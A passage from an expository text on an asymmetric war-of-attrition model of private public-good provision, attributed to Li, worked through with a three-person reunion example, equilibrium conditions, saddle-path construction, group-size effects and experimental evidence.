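The war ends as soon as one player concedes. Each player i has a cost cᵢ, a discount rate rᵢ and a value distribution, all of which everyone knows. The players' values are private and independent of each other. The distributions can have different ranges and shapes, but each must have a continuous density that is positive everywhere in its range. Each range must also extend below the player's cost, so that every player might be a type that never concedes. If two players concede at the same moment, they share the cost.

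The following example of a war of attrition shows how the solution works, with time measured in weeks. Ben is twice as impatient as the others, and everyone knows that Chloe doesn't care much about the reunion.

| | Ana | Ben | Chloe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value evenly spread between | 0 and 3 | 0 and 3 | 0 and 1.5 |
| Cost of organising | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Discount rate per week | 10% | 20% | 10% |
| Chance of being a never-conceding type | 1/3 | 1/3 | 2/3 |

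### Six conditions for an equilibrium

Li proves that the players' strategies form an equilibrium exactly when they meet six conditions, ignoring differences in strategy on sets of types that have probability zero.

1. **Who concedes.** Types below their cost never concede, and every type above it concedes at some finite date. Suppose Ana's value is 1.2 and she plans to wait forever. The chance that somebody else will still concede after a given week shrinks to zero as the weeks go by. But there is always at least a 2/9 chance that Ben and Chloe are both never-conceding types. So at some point she does better to organise the reunion herself.
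2. **Nobody runs out.** Each player's current type is always above his cost and approaches it over time, so types just above the cost wait arbitrarily long. As the current types come close to the costs, the indifference rates shrink towards zero and concessions slow down in proportion to the distance that is left. The current types therefore never cover the whole distance.
3. **At least two players are active from time zero.** An active player needs somebody to wait for.
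4. **At most one player exits instantly.** After time zero, no player concedes with positive probability at any single moment.
5. **No pauses.** Once a player is active, he stays active, and his current type falls continuously.
6. **Mutual indifference.** Between activation times, the active players' current types fall at exactly the speed that keeps every active player's current type indifferent.

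The third and fourth conditions hold for the same reasons as in Kambe's model, but the fifth needs a new argument. Suppose Ana stopped conceding in week 3 and resumed in week 5. None of her types would concede in between, so the same type would be about to concede at both dates. She is willing to concede in week 3, so the others' combined rate just afterwards must be at most her indifference rate, or she would gain by waiting. She is also willing to concede in week 5, so their rate just before that must be at least her indifference rate, or she would have gained by conceding earlier. But the total concession rate falls throughout the war, and while Ana is inactive, the total is just the others' combined rate, so that rate can't be at or below her indifference rate after week 3 and at or above it before week 5.

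This argument relies on the total rate falling, which Li can't assume before ruling out pauses. Li therefore proves both together, first for two conceding players, then for three, and so on. Li also shows, rather than assumes, that the players' incentives make their plans continuous and lead higher types to concede first.

The conditions are also sufficient. At any moment when Ana is active, the others concede at the rate that makes her current type indifferent. This rate exceeds her own indifference rate by r(current type − value)/c, so she gains by waiting if her value is below her current type and loses if it is above. Her expected payoff from waiting therefore rises until her current type reaches her value and falls from then on, so no other date is better for her than the one when they are equal.

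### How fast the current types fall

Let vᵢ be player i's current type, bᵢ = rᵢ(vᵢ − cᵢ)/cᵢ his indifference rate, and h the total concession rate. With M active players, h is the sum of their indifference rates divided by M − 1, and each active player concedes at the rate h − bᵢ, as in Kambe's model. But the indifference rates now change continuously because the current types do.

One more step turns a concession rate into a speed. If Ana's current type is v, she concedes during the next moment if her value lies in the narrow band of types about to concede. The probability of this is the width of the band times f(v)/F(v), the density at v divided by the probability that her value is at most v. Li calls this ratio the revelation rate. Her concession rate is therefore the speed at which her current type falls, multiplied by the revelation rate, and turning this around gives

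vᵢ′ = −(h − bᵢ)·Fᵢ(vᵢ)/fᵢ(vᵢ).

Each active player has one such equation, and the equations are linked through h. If values are uniformly distributed from zero, F(v)/f(v) equals v, so a current type of 3 falls three times as fast as a current type of 1 at the same concession rate.

In the example, Ana and Ben are active at the start, with current types of 3 and 2.25. Ana's indifference rate is 0.2 and Ben's is 0.25, so Ana concedes at a rate of 0.25 and Ben at 0.2. Ana's current type then falls by 0.75 per week and Ben's by 0.45. Ben's current type starts at 2.25 because he offers at time zero if his value is between 2.25 and 3, which happens 25% of the time.

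These types of Ben don't regret conceding at once. Just after time zero, Ana concedes at the rate that makes Ben's type 2.25 indifferent between conceding and waiting. Types with higher values would need a faster rate to keep waiting, but the rate Ben faces only slows over time.

### When a late player joins

Chloe takes no part until about five and a half weeks into the war. From then on, all three are active.

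| | Just after time zero | Just before Chloe joins | Just after she joins | At 27 weeks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana's current type | 3 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.10 |
| Ben's current type | 2.25 | 1.30 | 1.30 | 1.06 |
| Chloe's current type | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.10 |
| Ana's concession rate | 0.25 | 0.060 | 0.030 | 0.006 |
| Ben's concession rate | 0.20 | 0.050 | 0.020 | 0.004 |
| Chloe's concession rate | 0 | 0 | 0.030 | 0.006 |
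| Total concession rate | 0.45 | 0.110 | 0.080 | 0.016 |

The general pattern is the same with more players. At most one player exits instantly, at least two are active from the start, and the rest join at their activation times, one by one or several together, until everybody is active. Players stay active once they join, so the last stage involves all N players and lasts until somebody concedes, if anybody ever does.

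Ana and Ben concede at a combined rate of 0.45 at first and still at 0.110 just before Chloe becomes active. The rate that would make Chloe indifferent between waiting and conceding is at most 0.05, so she waits. In about 78% of cases, Ana or Ben has already offered by the time she becomes active.

When Chloe starts to concede at a rate of 0.030, Ana and Ben must each reduce their rates by 0.030 to keep the other indifferent. Their combined rate falls from 0.110 to 0.050, which is Chloe's indifference rate, and the total for all three players falls by 0.030. Ana's current type, which was falling by 0.09 per week, now falls by 0.045.

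Li proves that such a drop occurs at every activation time after zero. Between activation times, the total rate falls smoothly because every active player's current type values the good less and less. The date on which Chloe joins depends on what happens much later in the war.

### Why the war has to end on one path

Every current type must approach its cost without reaching it. Suppose that near the end of the war, Ana's and Chloe's current types are both 1.10 and Ben's is 1.061, as the solution requires. Ana and Chloe then each concede at a rate of 0.0061, and Ben concedes at a rate of 0.0039.

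Now suppose Ana's current type is 1.11 instead and the others' are unchanged. Ben and Chloe each have to speed up by 0.0005 to keep her waiting, and Ana has to slow down by 0.0005 to keep Ben indifferent despite Chloe's faster rate, so Ana falls further behind.

After about 11 weeks, the current types would be 1.074 for Ana, 1.042 for Chloe and 1.016 for Ben. Ana's indifference rate would then equal the sum of the other two, so her concession rate would be zero. After that, the equations would require her concession rate to be negative. Starting with an error a tenth as large would only delay the breakdown by some weeks.

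Raising all three current types in the right proportion keeps the war on the same path. For example, if they were 1.11 for Ana and Chloe and 1.067 for Ben, the war would be at a point about ten days earlier on that path.

In differential equations, a point with these properties is called a saddle point, after the shape of a mountain pass. A ball rolling down the ridge towards the pass comes to rest there only if it stays exactly on the ridge line. Otherwise it rolls off into a valley. Here the resting point is the combination of types at which every current type equals its cost, because all indifference rates would be zero there and the current types would not change.

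#### Counting the directions

Near the costs, simpler equations can replace the exact ones. Let xᵢ be the proportion by which the probability that player i is still holding out exceeds its final value, Fᵢ(cᵢ). With all N players active, these excesses approximately follow

xᵢ′ = gᵢxᵢ − (g₁x₁ + … + g_N x_N)/(N − 1), where gᵢ = (rᵢ/cᵢ)·Fᵢ(cᵢ)/fᵢ(cᵢ).

For values evenly spread from zero, gᵢ equals the discount rate, which is 0.1 for Ana and Chloe and 0.2 for Ben. The equations then have three basic solutions, each of which keeps the excesses in fixed proportions while they all grow or shrink at one rate:

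- The excesses of Ana, Ben and Chloe stand in the proportion 1 : 0.62 : 1 and shrink by about 6% per week.
- Ana's excess is too high and Chloe's too low by the same amount, or the other way round, and the error grows by about 10% per week.
- Ben's is too high and the other two are too low, or the other way round, and the error grows by about 16% per week.

Any position near the costs is a combination of these three. The current types reach the costs only if both growing parts are zero, which leaves only the first proportion.

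Li shows that with N players there is always one stable direction, in which the excesses shrink, and N − 1 unstable directions, in which they grow. This is easy to check when all the gᵢ equal some g. If every player has the same excess, it shrinks at the rate g/(N − 1), and if the excesses add up to zero, they grow at the rate g. Making the gᵢ unequal changes the rates and proportions, but as long as every gᵢ is positive, it doesn't change how many rates are positive and how many are negative. This follows from Sylvester's law of inertia, a result in linear algebra.

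The last requirement depends on the never-conceding types, because gᵢ is positive only if Fᵢ(cᵢ) is, meaning that player i has some chance of valuing the good below its cost. Li also shows that the stable direction has the same sign for every player, so along it the current types are either all above their costs or all below them. This is necessary for a war, because each current type has to fall to its cost from above.

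The simplified equations hold only close to the costs, but a standard theorem about saddle points extends the conclusion to the exact equations. Only one path leads to the costs from above, and Li calls it the saddle path. A player's plan in the last stage must therefore follow this path, and only the time when the stage begins can vary.

### Building the war backward

Although the saddle path has no last moment, it can still be used as the starting point for solving the war. Li traces the path backward in time from the costs to find which players were active at each moment.

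1. Follow the saddle path backward, with all players active. Every current type rises.
2. Stop when a current type first reaches the highest value its player can have. That player has no higher types who could have conceded earlier, so this is his activation time. If several players reach their upper limits together, they become active together.
3. Remove those players and continue backward with the rest, starting from the current types they have at that moment.
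4. Repeat until at most one player's current type is still below his upper limit. This moment is time zero. If one player is left, his types above his current type concede instantly.

In the example, Ana's and Chloe's current types rise together as we go back in time, since the two have the same cost, discount rate and revelation rate. They reach 1.5, Chloe's upper limit, when Ben's is at 1.30. Further back, only Ana and Ben are fighting. Another five and a half weeks back, Ana's current type reaches her upper limit of 3 while Ben's is at 2.25. Only Ben is still below his limit, so he is the one who exits instantly.

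If Ana's value could be as high as 5, the solution would be the same from the moment Chloe joins. But if we trace it back from there, Ben would reach his limit of 3 first, when Ana's current type was 4.28. Ana would then be the one to exit instantly, with a probability of 14%, and Chloe would join later.

It is also more practical to compute a solution backward in time. Errors that grow by 10% or 16% per week going forward shrink at the same rates going backward, so a slightly wrong starting point near the costs has little effect on the result. Running the equations forward would require an extremely accurate guess of the types at time zero, because any small error would eventually drive the players away from the path.

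#### Why the procedure always works

A backward calculation could fail if some player's concession rate reached zero, because his current type would then stop rising before it reached his limit. Li rules this out. As the calculation goes back in time, Ana's concession rate rises when the others' current types rise and falls when her own type rises. But the more slowly she concedes, the more slowly her own type rises. If her rate came close to zero, her type would hardly change, while the others' rising types would still raise her rate. Therefore, if all the active players have positive rates at one date, they had positive rates at every earlier date in the same stage.

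The same holds when a player leaves the calculation. Without Chloe, Ana and Ben have to concede faster to keep each other willing to wait, so their rates jump up as time runs backward. Since all rates stay above zero, some current type reaches its limit after a finite time, and the procedure ends after at most N − 1 stages.

The plans built in this way meet all six conditions, so an equilibrium exists. It is the only one, because the conditions leave no choice at any step. The last stage must follow the saddle path. It must begin exactly where the first current type reaches its limit, since a late player can't join with some of his types already gone. The current types at that moment determine the previous stage, and so on back to time zero. Li calls the equilibrium essentially unique because a type with probability zero, such as an Ana whose value exactly equals her cost, could act differently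 without affecting anybody else.

### Why the two-player arguments are not enough

Fudenberg and Tirole ranked the candidate solutions of the two-player war and showed that at most one of them ends correctly, with the players' current types reaching the costs. The ranking works because each player's concession rate depends only on the other's current type. If Ana's current type is the same in two candidates at some date, but Ben's is higher in the first, then Ana concedes faster in the first, and her type falls below its level in the second. Ben then concedes more slowly in the first, which widens the gap between his types in the two candidates. The gaps never close, so the two candidates can't both end correctly.

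With Chloe in the war, the comparison can fail at the first step. Suppose Ben's indifference rate is 0.01 higher in the first candidate than in the second, and Chloe's is 0.01 lower. Ana's concession rate depends on the sum of the two, so it is the same in both candidates. Neither candidate is higher overall, because Ben's rate is higher in the first and Chloe's is higher in the second. With three players, the solutions have two free constants instead of one, so they can't be put in a single order from low to high.

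Ponsati and Sakovics instead simplify the equations close to the costs. With two players, this leaves only one unknown, the ratio in which the two current types approach their costs. The simplified equations determine the square of that ratio, which gives one positive and one negative candidate, and only the positive one makes both types fall towards their costs. With N players, there are N − 1 ratios, and each depends on the others. Finding a suitable set of ratios is no longer enough, because the solution could in principle approach the costs as a mixture of several sets. Li also simplifies the equations near the costs, but then needs the count of stable and unstable directions to rule out such mixtures.

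With two players, Li's saddle path is the one Ponsati and Sakovics selected, and it has an explicit equation. The integral of b(v)·f(v)/F(v) from the cost to a player's current type is always the same for both players, where b(v) is the indifference rate of type v. If Ana and Ben fought without Chloe, this would give a − ln a − 1 = 2(b − ln b − 1) for their current types a and b, and Ben would offer at once if his value were above 2.27. No such equation is known for three players who differ in general ways, so one has to calculate the path.

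The same mathematics appears in first-price auctions, where bids are sealed and the highest bidder pays his bid. Li credits the method of counting directions to Fibich and Gavish, who used it in 2012 for auctions in which the bidders differ. In those auctions, however, the solution moves away from the saddle point along the unstable directions. With more than two bidders there are several such directions, so the saddle point alone doesn't determine a single equilibrium. In the war of attrition, the solution moves towards the saddle point, and only one direction leads there.

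### If every type values the good above its cost

The theorem requires that some types prefer going without the good to providing it. Li shows what can go wrong without such types, using a war between two players who always value the good above its cost.

Suppose only Ana and Ben are involved, both discount at 10% per week, and both values are evenly spread between 1.5 and 3. Organising still costs 1, so either would organise the reunion if the other didn't. Even a player with the lowest value has an indifference rate of 0.05. Each therefore has to concede at a rate of at least 0.05 to keep the other waiting, so the probability that either is still holding out shrinks to zero.

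This happens wherever the current types start. If Ana's current type starts at 3, Ben's can also start at 3, and then nobody offers at once. Ben's can instead start at 2, so that he offers at once two thirds of the time, or at 1.515, so that he does so 99% of the time. Each starting point gives an equilibrium, as it does with the roles exchanged. There are also equilibria in which one of them offers at once regardless of value. Nalebuff and Riley (1985) found a similar continuum in the prize war.

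If some types never concede, each player has only a limited share of types who can, and these shares have to shrink in the right proportion. If every type can concede, the shares shrink to zero from any starting point, so how the war ends doesn't restrict how it begins. A unique prediction is therefore plausible for a reunion that some people don't care about, but not for two parents who would each rather get up than let the baby cry all night.

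### Compared with two types per player

Kambe and Li both solve the war backward and find at most one instant exit, late activation times and a total rate that never rises. Kambe can start from the finite date by which every able player has conceded. With continuous values there is no such date, so the solution has to start from the path into the costs instead.

In Kambe's model, a player can finish early, as Ana did when her value was known to be 4 and the others' were 2.5 and 2, so the backward calculation may have to bring players back in. In Li's procedure, an active player remains active for the rest of the war, so players only leave the calculation as it goes back in time.

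The two models can still give nearly the same outcome. Suppose that an able Ana's value is almost certainly very close to 4, with a tiny probability spread between 1 and 4. Her types near 4 concede in the first weeks, much as in Kambe's model. Her current type then drops quickly through the unlikely values to about 3.5, where Ben's and Chloe's combined concession rate is just enough to keep her waiting. She is formally still active after that, but her remaining able types have so little probability that she concedes at a negligible rate, and an observer would see Ben and Chloe fighting on their own.

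Two numbers describe a player in Kambe's model: his indifference rate and his probability of being unable to concede. In Li's model, the whole value distribution above the cost matters, since it determines how quickly the current type has to fall to produce a given concession rate. Two players with the same cost, patience and chance of never conceding can therefore behave differently at the same value.

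## Reading off who concedes earlier and how long the delay is

Calculating exactly when Ana, Ben or Chloe will offer usually takes a computer. You don't need one to work out which of two players with the same value gives in earlier, or how much a large group loses by waiting.

### Lower cost and greater impatience

In the three-player example, Ben is twice as impatient as Ana and otherwise identical to her. Li proves that if two players differ only in impatience, the more impatient one concedes earlier at every value. If Ana and Ben both value the reunion at 1.5, Ben offers first, because his current type has already fallen to 1.30 when hers reaches 1.5. If two players differ only in cost, the one with the lower cost concedes earlier at every value. Neither result depends on who else is in the war.

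These results compare people with the same value. If Ana values the reunion at 2.5 and Ben values it at 1.2, Ana offers long before Ben.

Impatience and a low cost both raise a player's indifference rate, r(v − c)/c, so he stops waiting sooner against the same opponents. But Ana and Ben face different opponents, since Ana faces Ben and Chloe while Ben faces Ana and Chloe. The proof can still compare them because a player's own concession rate and his opponents' combined concession rate add up to the same total for everyone.

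Suppose Ben's current type were at least as high as Ana's at some date when both are active. His indifference rate would then be higher than hers, so his opponents would concede faster than hers, and he would concede more slowly than she would. His current type would therefore stay above hers. From then on, he would have at least as large a share of types left to concede as she did, and he would always get through them more slowly. This is impossible because both must use up these types in the long run.

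Suppose organising costs Ana 1.2 and Ben 1, and they are equally patient. Ana's current type is then higher than Ben's throughout. If the two were ever equal, Ana would have the lower indifference rate and would concede faster, so her type would drop below Ben's and could never get back above it. That is impossible, because in the long run her type approaches 1.2 and his approaches 1.

### What the others believe about a player

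Two players with the same cost and patience can concede at different times even when they have the same value, because the others hold different beliefs about them. If Ana's revelation rate, f(v)/F(v), is higher than Ben's at every value, she concedes earlier than Ben would with the same value.

Suppose Ana and Ben are the only two players, with a cost of 1 and a discount rate of 10% per week. Ben's value is evenly spread between 0 and 3. Ana's also lies between 0 and 3, but high values are more likely: the chance that it is at most v is (v/3)², which makes it 2 on average instead of 1.5. Her revelation rate is 2/v, twice Ben's. The two-player equation for the current types a and b becomes

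2(a − ln a − 1) = b − ln b − 1.

When b is 3, a is 2.27, so Ana offers at time zero if her value is above 2.27, which happens 43% of the time. If both value the reunion at 2, Ana offers after ten days and Ben after a month. If her value were evenly spread like his, both would offer after 20 days.

Li attributes this to free riding. Ben knows that Ana probably cares a lot and may well offer soon, so he waits longer. Ana then has less to gain from waiting for Ben, so she offers earlier, even if she cares no more than he does. People who seem to care about a public good therefore offer to provide it sooner.

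### Why a higher revelation rate doesn't settle who starts

In that example, Ana concedes earlier at every value and is also the one who may offer at time zero, but the two need not go together. If Ben stays the same but the chance that Ana's value is at most v becomes v²/3, her highest possible value is 1.73 and her revelation rate is still 2/v. She and Ben are then equally likely to value the reunion at less than 1 and never offer.

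| | Same highest value | Same chance of never conceding |
|---|---|---|
| Ana's highest value | 3 | 1.73 |
| Ben's highest value | 3 | 3 |
| Chance that Ana never concedes | 1/9 | 1/3 |
| Chance that Ben never concedes | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Who may offer at time zero | Ana, with probability 43% | Ben, with probability 30% |
| Ana offers at value 1.5 after | 6.8 weeks | 3.2 weeks |
| Ben offers at value 1.5 after | 10.5 weeks | 6.8 weeks |

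At value 1.5, Ana offers before Ben in both columns, but the instant exit is Ana's in the first column and Ben's in the second. Both wars follow the same path of current types and differ only in where they start on it.

If two players are equally likely to be never-conceding types, the one with the higher revelation rate must have the lower highest value, because her cumulative probability starts from the same level at the cost and reaches 100% at a lower value. Here that player is Ana, so Ben has types with higher values than any of hers, and some of them offer before any type of hers would. Once both players are conceding, Ana has the lower current type and concedes at the faster rate. Each must have conceded with the same probability, two thirds, by the end, so Ben must start conceding earlier.

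The reversal also holds in wars with more players, where it can determine who becomes active first. If two players have the same highest value, the one with the higher revelation rate becomes active first or exits instantly. If they instead have the same chance of never conceding, the one with the lower rate does so.

The revelation rate only compares how soon two players with the same value will offer, so a high rate is not quite the same as a reputation for caring. In the right-hand column, Ana is less likely than Ben to have a value above any level between 1 and 3, and at every moment Ben is more likely to have offered already.

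Comparing two wars can also give a different answer from comparing two players in one war. If Ana's and Ben's values both followed Ana's distribution from the left-hand column, a player with value 2 would offer after 5.8 weeks, twice as long as when both values are evenly spread. Each player needs the other to concede at a certain rate, and when types are packed more densely at the top, the types conceding at each moment can fall more slowly and still produce that rate. Fudenberg and Tirole found the same in their duopoly, where firms stay in longer if high costs are more likely for both.

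### Perceived strength in the two wars

Seeming to care more helps a player win the bedroom in a prize war, whereas in the other war it leaves them organising the party. In a prize war, players with low values concede first, so a rival who probably values the prize highly will probably hold out, and giving in early is sensible. In Myatt's ranking of strength, the counterpart of the revelation rate is the density at v divided by the probability that the value is above v, since the types still fighting in a prize war are the higher ones. The stronger player is the one for whom this ratio is always lower.

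When all values are above zero, Myatt's ranking determines who may give in at time zero. The revelation rate cannot do this on its own, and the ranking also requires the stronger player's lowest and highest possible values to be at least as high as her rival's. A matching condition in the public-good war would rule out the right-hand column, where Ana has the higher revelation rate but her highest possible value is lower.

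Small differences in perceived strength decide Myatt's prize war but hardly matter in the reunion. If the chance that Ana's value is at most v is (v/3)^1.1, her average value is 1.57, compared with Ben's 1.5, and she offers at time zero only 4.5% of the time. Types that never concede are too common in the reunion for a slight advantage to make exit nearly certain.

### What a large group loses

*Dragon-slaying and ballroom dancing* (Bliss and Nalebuff, 1984) studies the private supply of a public good as the number of players grows, when players are identical except for their private costs. Li extends this many-player limit to a population of several groups. Everyone has the same cost and discount rate, but each group has its own distribution of values and keeps a fixed share of the population as the population grows.

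In the limit, the good loses a share c/v̄ of its value to delay, where c is the cost of providing it and v̄ is the highest value any player can have. If organising a reunion for a whole school year costs 1 and nobody can value it above 3, the loss is one third.

The result comes from the indifference of a person with the highest value, whose indifference rate is r(v̄ − c)/c, or 0.2 per week in the example. The total concession rate can't stay above this, because then nobody would want to offer. It can't stay below it either, because then everyone with a value close to 3 would offer immediately. If an offer arrives at a constant rate x, the delay multiplies the value of the good by x/(x + r). When x is the indifference rate, this factor is 1 − c/v̄, or two thirds in the example, and the average wait is five weeks.

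The concession rate would soon fall in a small group but barely changes in a large one. With 100 people whose values are evenly spread between 0 and 3, each concedes at a rate of about 0.002 per week, and the value at which people concede falls by about 0.006 per week. After five weeks it is still 2.97. So only people with values very close to 3 concede early, but a large group is likely to include one.

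Everyone expects to lose a third of their value. A person with value 3 expects a payoff of 2, one with value 1.5 expects 1, and one with value 0.6, who would never organise anything, expects 0.4. Nearly all of the loss comes from waiting, because in a large group somebody is almost certainly willing to offer.

Apart from its upper limit, the distribution of values doesn't matter in a large group. The current types fall faster when high values are rare and more slowly when they are common, so enough people are offering to keep the total concession rate near 0.2. If two large school years both have a highest possible value of 3, they lose about the same amount even if a typical person values the reunion at 2.5 in one and 0.5 in the other.

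The loss disappears only if c/v̄ is zero. Bliss and Nalebuff proved that a large group attains the first best, which means getting the good immediately. Li treats their theorem as the case in which the lowest possible cost is zero. A large enough group then contains somebody whose cost of providing the good is close to zero. If the cost is positive and values are bounded, the loss remains however large the group is. It would be about 3% if some people could value the reunion at 30.

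The same holds later in the war, with the highest remaining value in place of v̄. If nobody has offered by the time the highest remaining value has fallen to 2, the expected loss from further waiting is one half. A long silence means that everyone's value is low, although long silences are rare in large groups.

### Groups that wait for a long time

Suppose half the students in a school year are like Ana, with values evenly spread between 0 and 3, and half are like Chloe, with values evenly spread between 0 and 1.5. Everyone discounts at 10% per week. A Chloe with the highest value, 1.5, has an indifference rate of only 0.05 per week, while the Anas concede at a combined rate of about 0.2 per week for a long time. So the Chloes wait until the Anas' current type falls to 1.5.

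Each Ana must have offered by that time with probability one half if nobody else had. But each Ana concedes more slowly when there are more Anas, so the wait grows in proportion to their number.

| Number of Anas | The Chloes become active after | Chance that nobody has offered by then |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 7 weeks | 25% |
| 10 | 62 weeks | 0.1% |
| 50 | 6.5 years | practically zero |

Li proves this for distributions of any shape. Once a group exceeds a certain size, it becomes active later than any group whose highest value is greater, and the delay grows at least in proportion to the population. In a large society, someone else will almost certainly provide the good before anyone in the lower group would.

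If two groups have the same highest value, the revelation rate determines which becomes active first, but the gap stays small. In Li's example, the cost is 1, one group's values are evenly spread between 0 and 2, and the other's between −1 and 2, so some members of the second group would rather not have the good. With a discount rate of 10% per week, the first group becomes active about one week before the other, even in a very large population.

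### Do more players mean more delay?

*Let George Do It* cites Mancur Olson's 1965 claim that larger groups fall further short of the best supply of a collective good. It also discusses the volunteer's dilemma, sociologist Andreas Diekmann's 1985 model in which everyone decides once, at the same time, whether to volunteer.

If everyone values the reunion at 3 and organising costs 1, each person in this game is indifferent between volunteering and not volunteering when there is a one-third chance that no one else volunteers. The chance that nobody volunteers is then 11% with two people and 19% with three, and it approaches 33% as the group grows, so Olson's claim holds in this game.

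When people can wait and see, each type waits longer in a larger group, but a larger group is also more likely to include somebody with a high value, who offers early. The table shows both effects for identical players whose values are evenly spread between 0 and 3.

| Players | Someone with value 2 offers after | Half of all wars end within | Nobody ever offers | Share of value lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
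| 2 | 2.9 weeks | 2.3 weeks | 11% | 33% |
| 3 | 5.8 weeks | 2.8 weeks | 4% | 33% |
| 10 | 26 weeks | 3.3 weeks | 0.002% | 33% |
| 100 | 285 weeks | 3.4 weeks | practically never | 33% |

A person with value 2 waits about a hundred times as long in a group of 100 as in a group of two, but the typical war lasts only about a week longer. The loss from the extra delay exactly offsets the benefit of the smaller risk that the reunion never takes place, so the expected loss is one third at every group size.

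Whether the two effects cancel depends on the distribution. The next table gives the share of value lost when the highest value is again 3 and the cost is 1, but low values are either more common or less common.

| Players | Low values common, F(v) = √(v/3) | Evenly spread, F(v) = v/3 | Low values rare, F(v) = (v/3)² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 47% | 33% | 26% |
| 3 | 42% | 33% | 29% |
| 10 | 36% | 33% | 32% |
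| Very many | 33% | 33% | 33% |

So adding players raises the loss if most people care about the good, because either of two such people would probably act soon, and extra players mainly give each of them a reason to wait. It lowers the loss if most people don't care, because the main danger with two such people is that neither is willing to act, and adding players makes that less likely.

A larger group benefits those who care least. When values are evenly spread, someone with a value of 3 expects a payoff of 2 whatever the size of the group. Someone with a value below 1, who never offers, expects 45% of his value with one other person, 55% with two others, and 67% in a very large group.

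Similar results hold when the players differ. Suppose that all values are evenly spread from zero, everyone discounts at 10%, and Ana and Ben can each value the reunion at up to 3. If Chloe joins them, the expected loss stays at one third as long as her highest possible value isn't above 3. Raising the highest possible value among all the players does change the loss. If Ana's value could be as high as 5, she would offer at time zero whenever it was above 3, which is 40% of the time. In the other 60%, the war would go on as before with a loss of one third, so the overall loss would be one fifth. Nobody would wait longer, because the other types' concession times don't depend on the highest possible value.

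With other distributions, changing a less keen player's highest value also has an effect, but a small one. In an example Li computes, two players have highest values of 3 and 2.5, and the third player's highest value rises from 1.2 to 2.4. This reduces the loss from 57% to 54% when low values are more common, and raises it from 18% to 19.5% when high values are more common.

In *Preemption Contests Between Groups*, Barbieri, Konrad and Malueg (2019) add a race to the war of attrition. Several groups compete for one prize, and the first person to take a costly action wins it for his whole group, as when the head of one company lobbies for protection of an entire industry. Members hope that a colleague will act, but they also fear that a rival group will act first. As in the game without a race, a person with a given cost is more reluctant to act in a larger group, yet the contest may end earlier.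 Adding more competing groups reduces delay.

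## Checking the solution against experiments and field data

Nobody seems to have tested the predictions that need at least three players who differ beforehand: some players start conceding late, the total concession rate falls when one of them starts, and at most one player concedes at time zero. In experiments with groups, everyone knew the costs, and experiments with private costs mostly used pairs. The main field study covers markets with up to ten competitors but treats the competitors as identical beforehand.

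### Groups in which everyone knows the costs

Bilodeau, Childs and Mestelman (2001), in *Volunteering a Public Service*, ran a war of attrition experiment that ended when one member of a group volunteered to lead it. The leader bore a private cost, and every member gained. According to *Less fighting than expected* (Hörisch and Kirchkamp, 2008), the groups had three members, who knew each other's costs. The game has many equilibria, but only one is subgame-perfect, meaning that every player's plan remains sensible at every later point. In that equilibrium somebody volunteers at once, but the participants waited substantially longer.

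Bilodeau and colleagues suggest that the participants couldn't predict how the others would play but still tried to maximise their expected payoff, and find that this explanation generally fits the data well. If so, a participant who knew both rivals' costs was still in something like Ana's position, guessing how soon somebody else would give in. But the experiment can't test late activation, because the theory for known costs predicts no war in which a player could start late.

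Otsubo and Rapoport (2008), in *Dynamic Volunteer's Dilemmas over a Finite Horizon*, studied a game with identical players and no private information, in which payoffs shrink until somebody volunteers or time runs out. Lin (2013), in *Other-regarding Preferences in Experimental Dynamic Volunteer's Dilemmas*, lists the use of pairs as a departure from their design, so their groups had more than two members. In some equilibria one person volunteers immediately, and in the symmetric one everybody randomises. Participants largely failed to settle on one immediate volunteer. On average, they volunteered earlier than the symmetric equilibrium predicts, and more readily when volunteering cost less.

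One experiment found that players waited longer than predicted and the other that they waited less, but the predictions differed. If the prediction is that somebody volunteers at once, any delay is too long. Otsubo and Rapoport also found that people with identical payoffs differed considerably in how much they free rode, so fixing the payoffs in an experiment doesn't make the players identical.

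Other group experiments do not involve waiting. Kopányi-Peuker (2018), in *Yes, I'll do it*, varied group size and cost in a large laboratory experiment, but participants decided only once whether to volunteer, so the experiment tests Diekmann's volunteer's dilemma rather than the war of attrition.

### Pairs with private costs

In an experiment with 238 participants, Hörisch and Kirchkamp tested the two-player war of attrition with private information. Two bidders compete for a prize worth 100 while a clock runs, and the first to stop the clock loses. Each second costs each bidder an amount that only that bidder knows, for example between 2.2 and 4.4. In the symmetric equilibrium, a bidder whose cost is 3.3 per second holds out for about 18 seconds.

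In the version with a running clock, participants' stopping times responded about 18% less to their costs than the equilibrium predicts, and the two bidders together spent 21% less than predicted. In a second version, bidders named a maximum time in advance and the computer worked out the result. Stopping times then responded 8% less than predicted, a gap that could be chance, and spending was 11% below the prediction. Participants did not move closer to the prediction over 24 rounds, and it made no difference whether they met the same opponent six times in a row or a new one each round.

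Hörisch and Kirchkamp show that risk aversion lowers the predicted stopping times, but it can't explain the gap between the two versions, because with two bidders they are strategically the same game. Seeing their costs rise may have made people give up sooner.

The experiment also had no types that never concede, so the two-player war still has a free constant and therefore many equilibria. The 18% is the distance from the symmetric equilibrium, which is the natural choice for strangers in identical roles. The experiment therefore tests a selected equilibrium rather than a unique one.

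Lin's experiment had 112 participants play a public-good war in pairs. Before the clock started, each participant chose a stopping time from 0 to 30 or chose never to stop, and the earlier choice ended the war. At time zero, the volunteer received 3 in one version and about 7 in the other, while the partner received about 21. These payoffs fell towards 1, the amount each received if nobody volunteered, with the part above 1 shrinking by roughly a tenth per period. Neither partner's payoffs were private.

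Participants also played against a computer that replayed decisions other people had made earlier. The risk of waiting was about the same, but no one else would gain if they volunteered.

| Share of choices | Against people | Against the computer |
|---|---|---|
| Volunteer at once, costly version | 4–6% | 19% |
| Never volunteer, costly version | 48–54% | 38% |
| Volunteer at once, cheaper version | 8–10% | 15% |
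| Never volunteer, cheaper version | 27–30% | 19% |

Lin attributes the difference to envy, since people were less willing to volunteer when somebody else would profit more than they did. Practice doesn't explain it, because participants behaved similarly against people before and after the computer rounds. Lin's formulas imply that purely selfish players in the symmetric equilibrium would not volunteer at all about 65% of the time in the costly version and 21% in the cheaper one. The actual rate in play against people was lower than this in the costly version and higher in the cheaper one.

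In the theory, envy has the same effect as a lower payoff from conceding. It lowers a player's indifference rate and can make him a never-conceding type even when his experimental payoffs imply that he should eventually concede. An experimenter therefore can't infer the share of such types from those payoffs alone.

*Fight or Flight*, by van Leeuwen, Offerman and van de Ven, reports another two-player experiment, on a waiting game in which players have private strength and can fight as well as wait or flee. For some payoffs, the theory predicts that weaker players flee before others fight, and the experiment supports the theory's key predictions.

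### Closing cinemas

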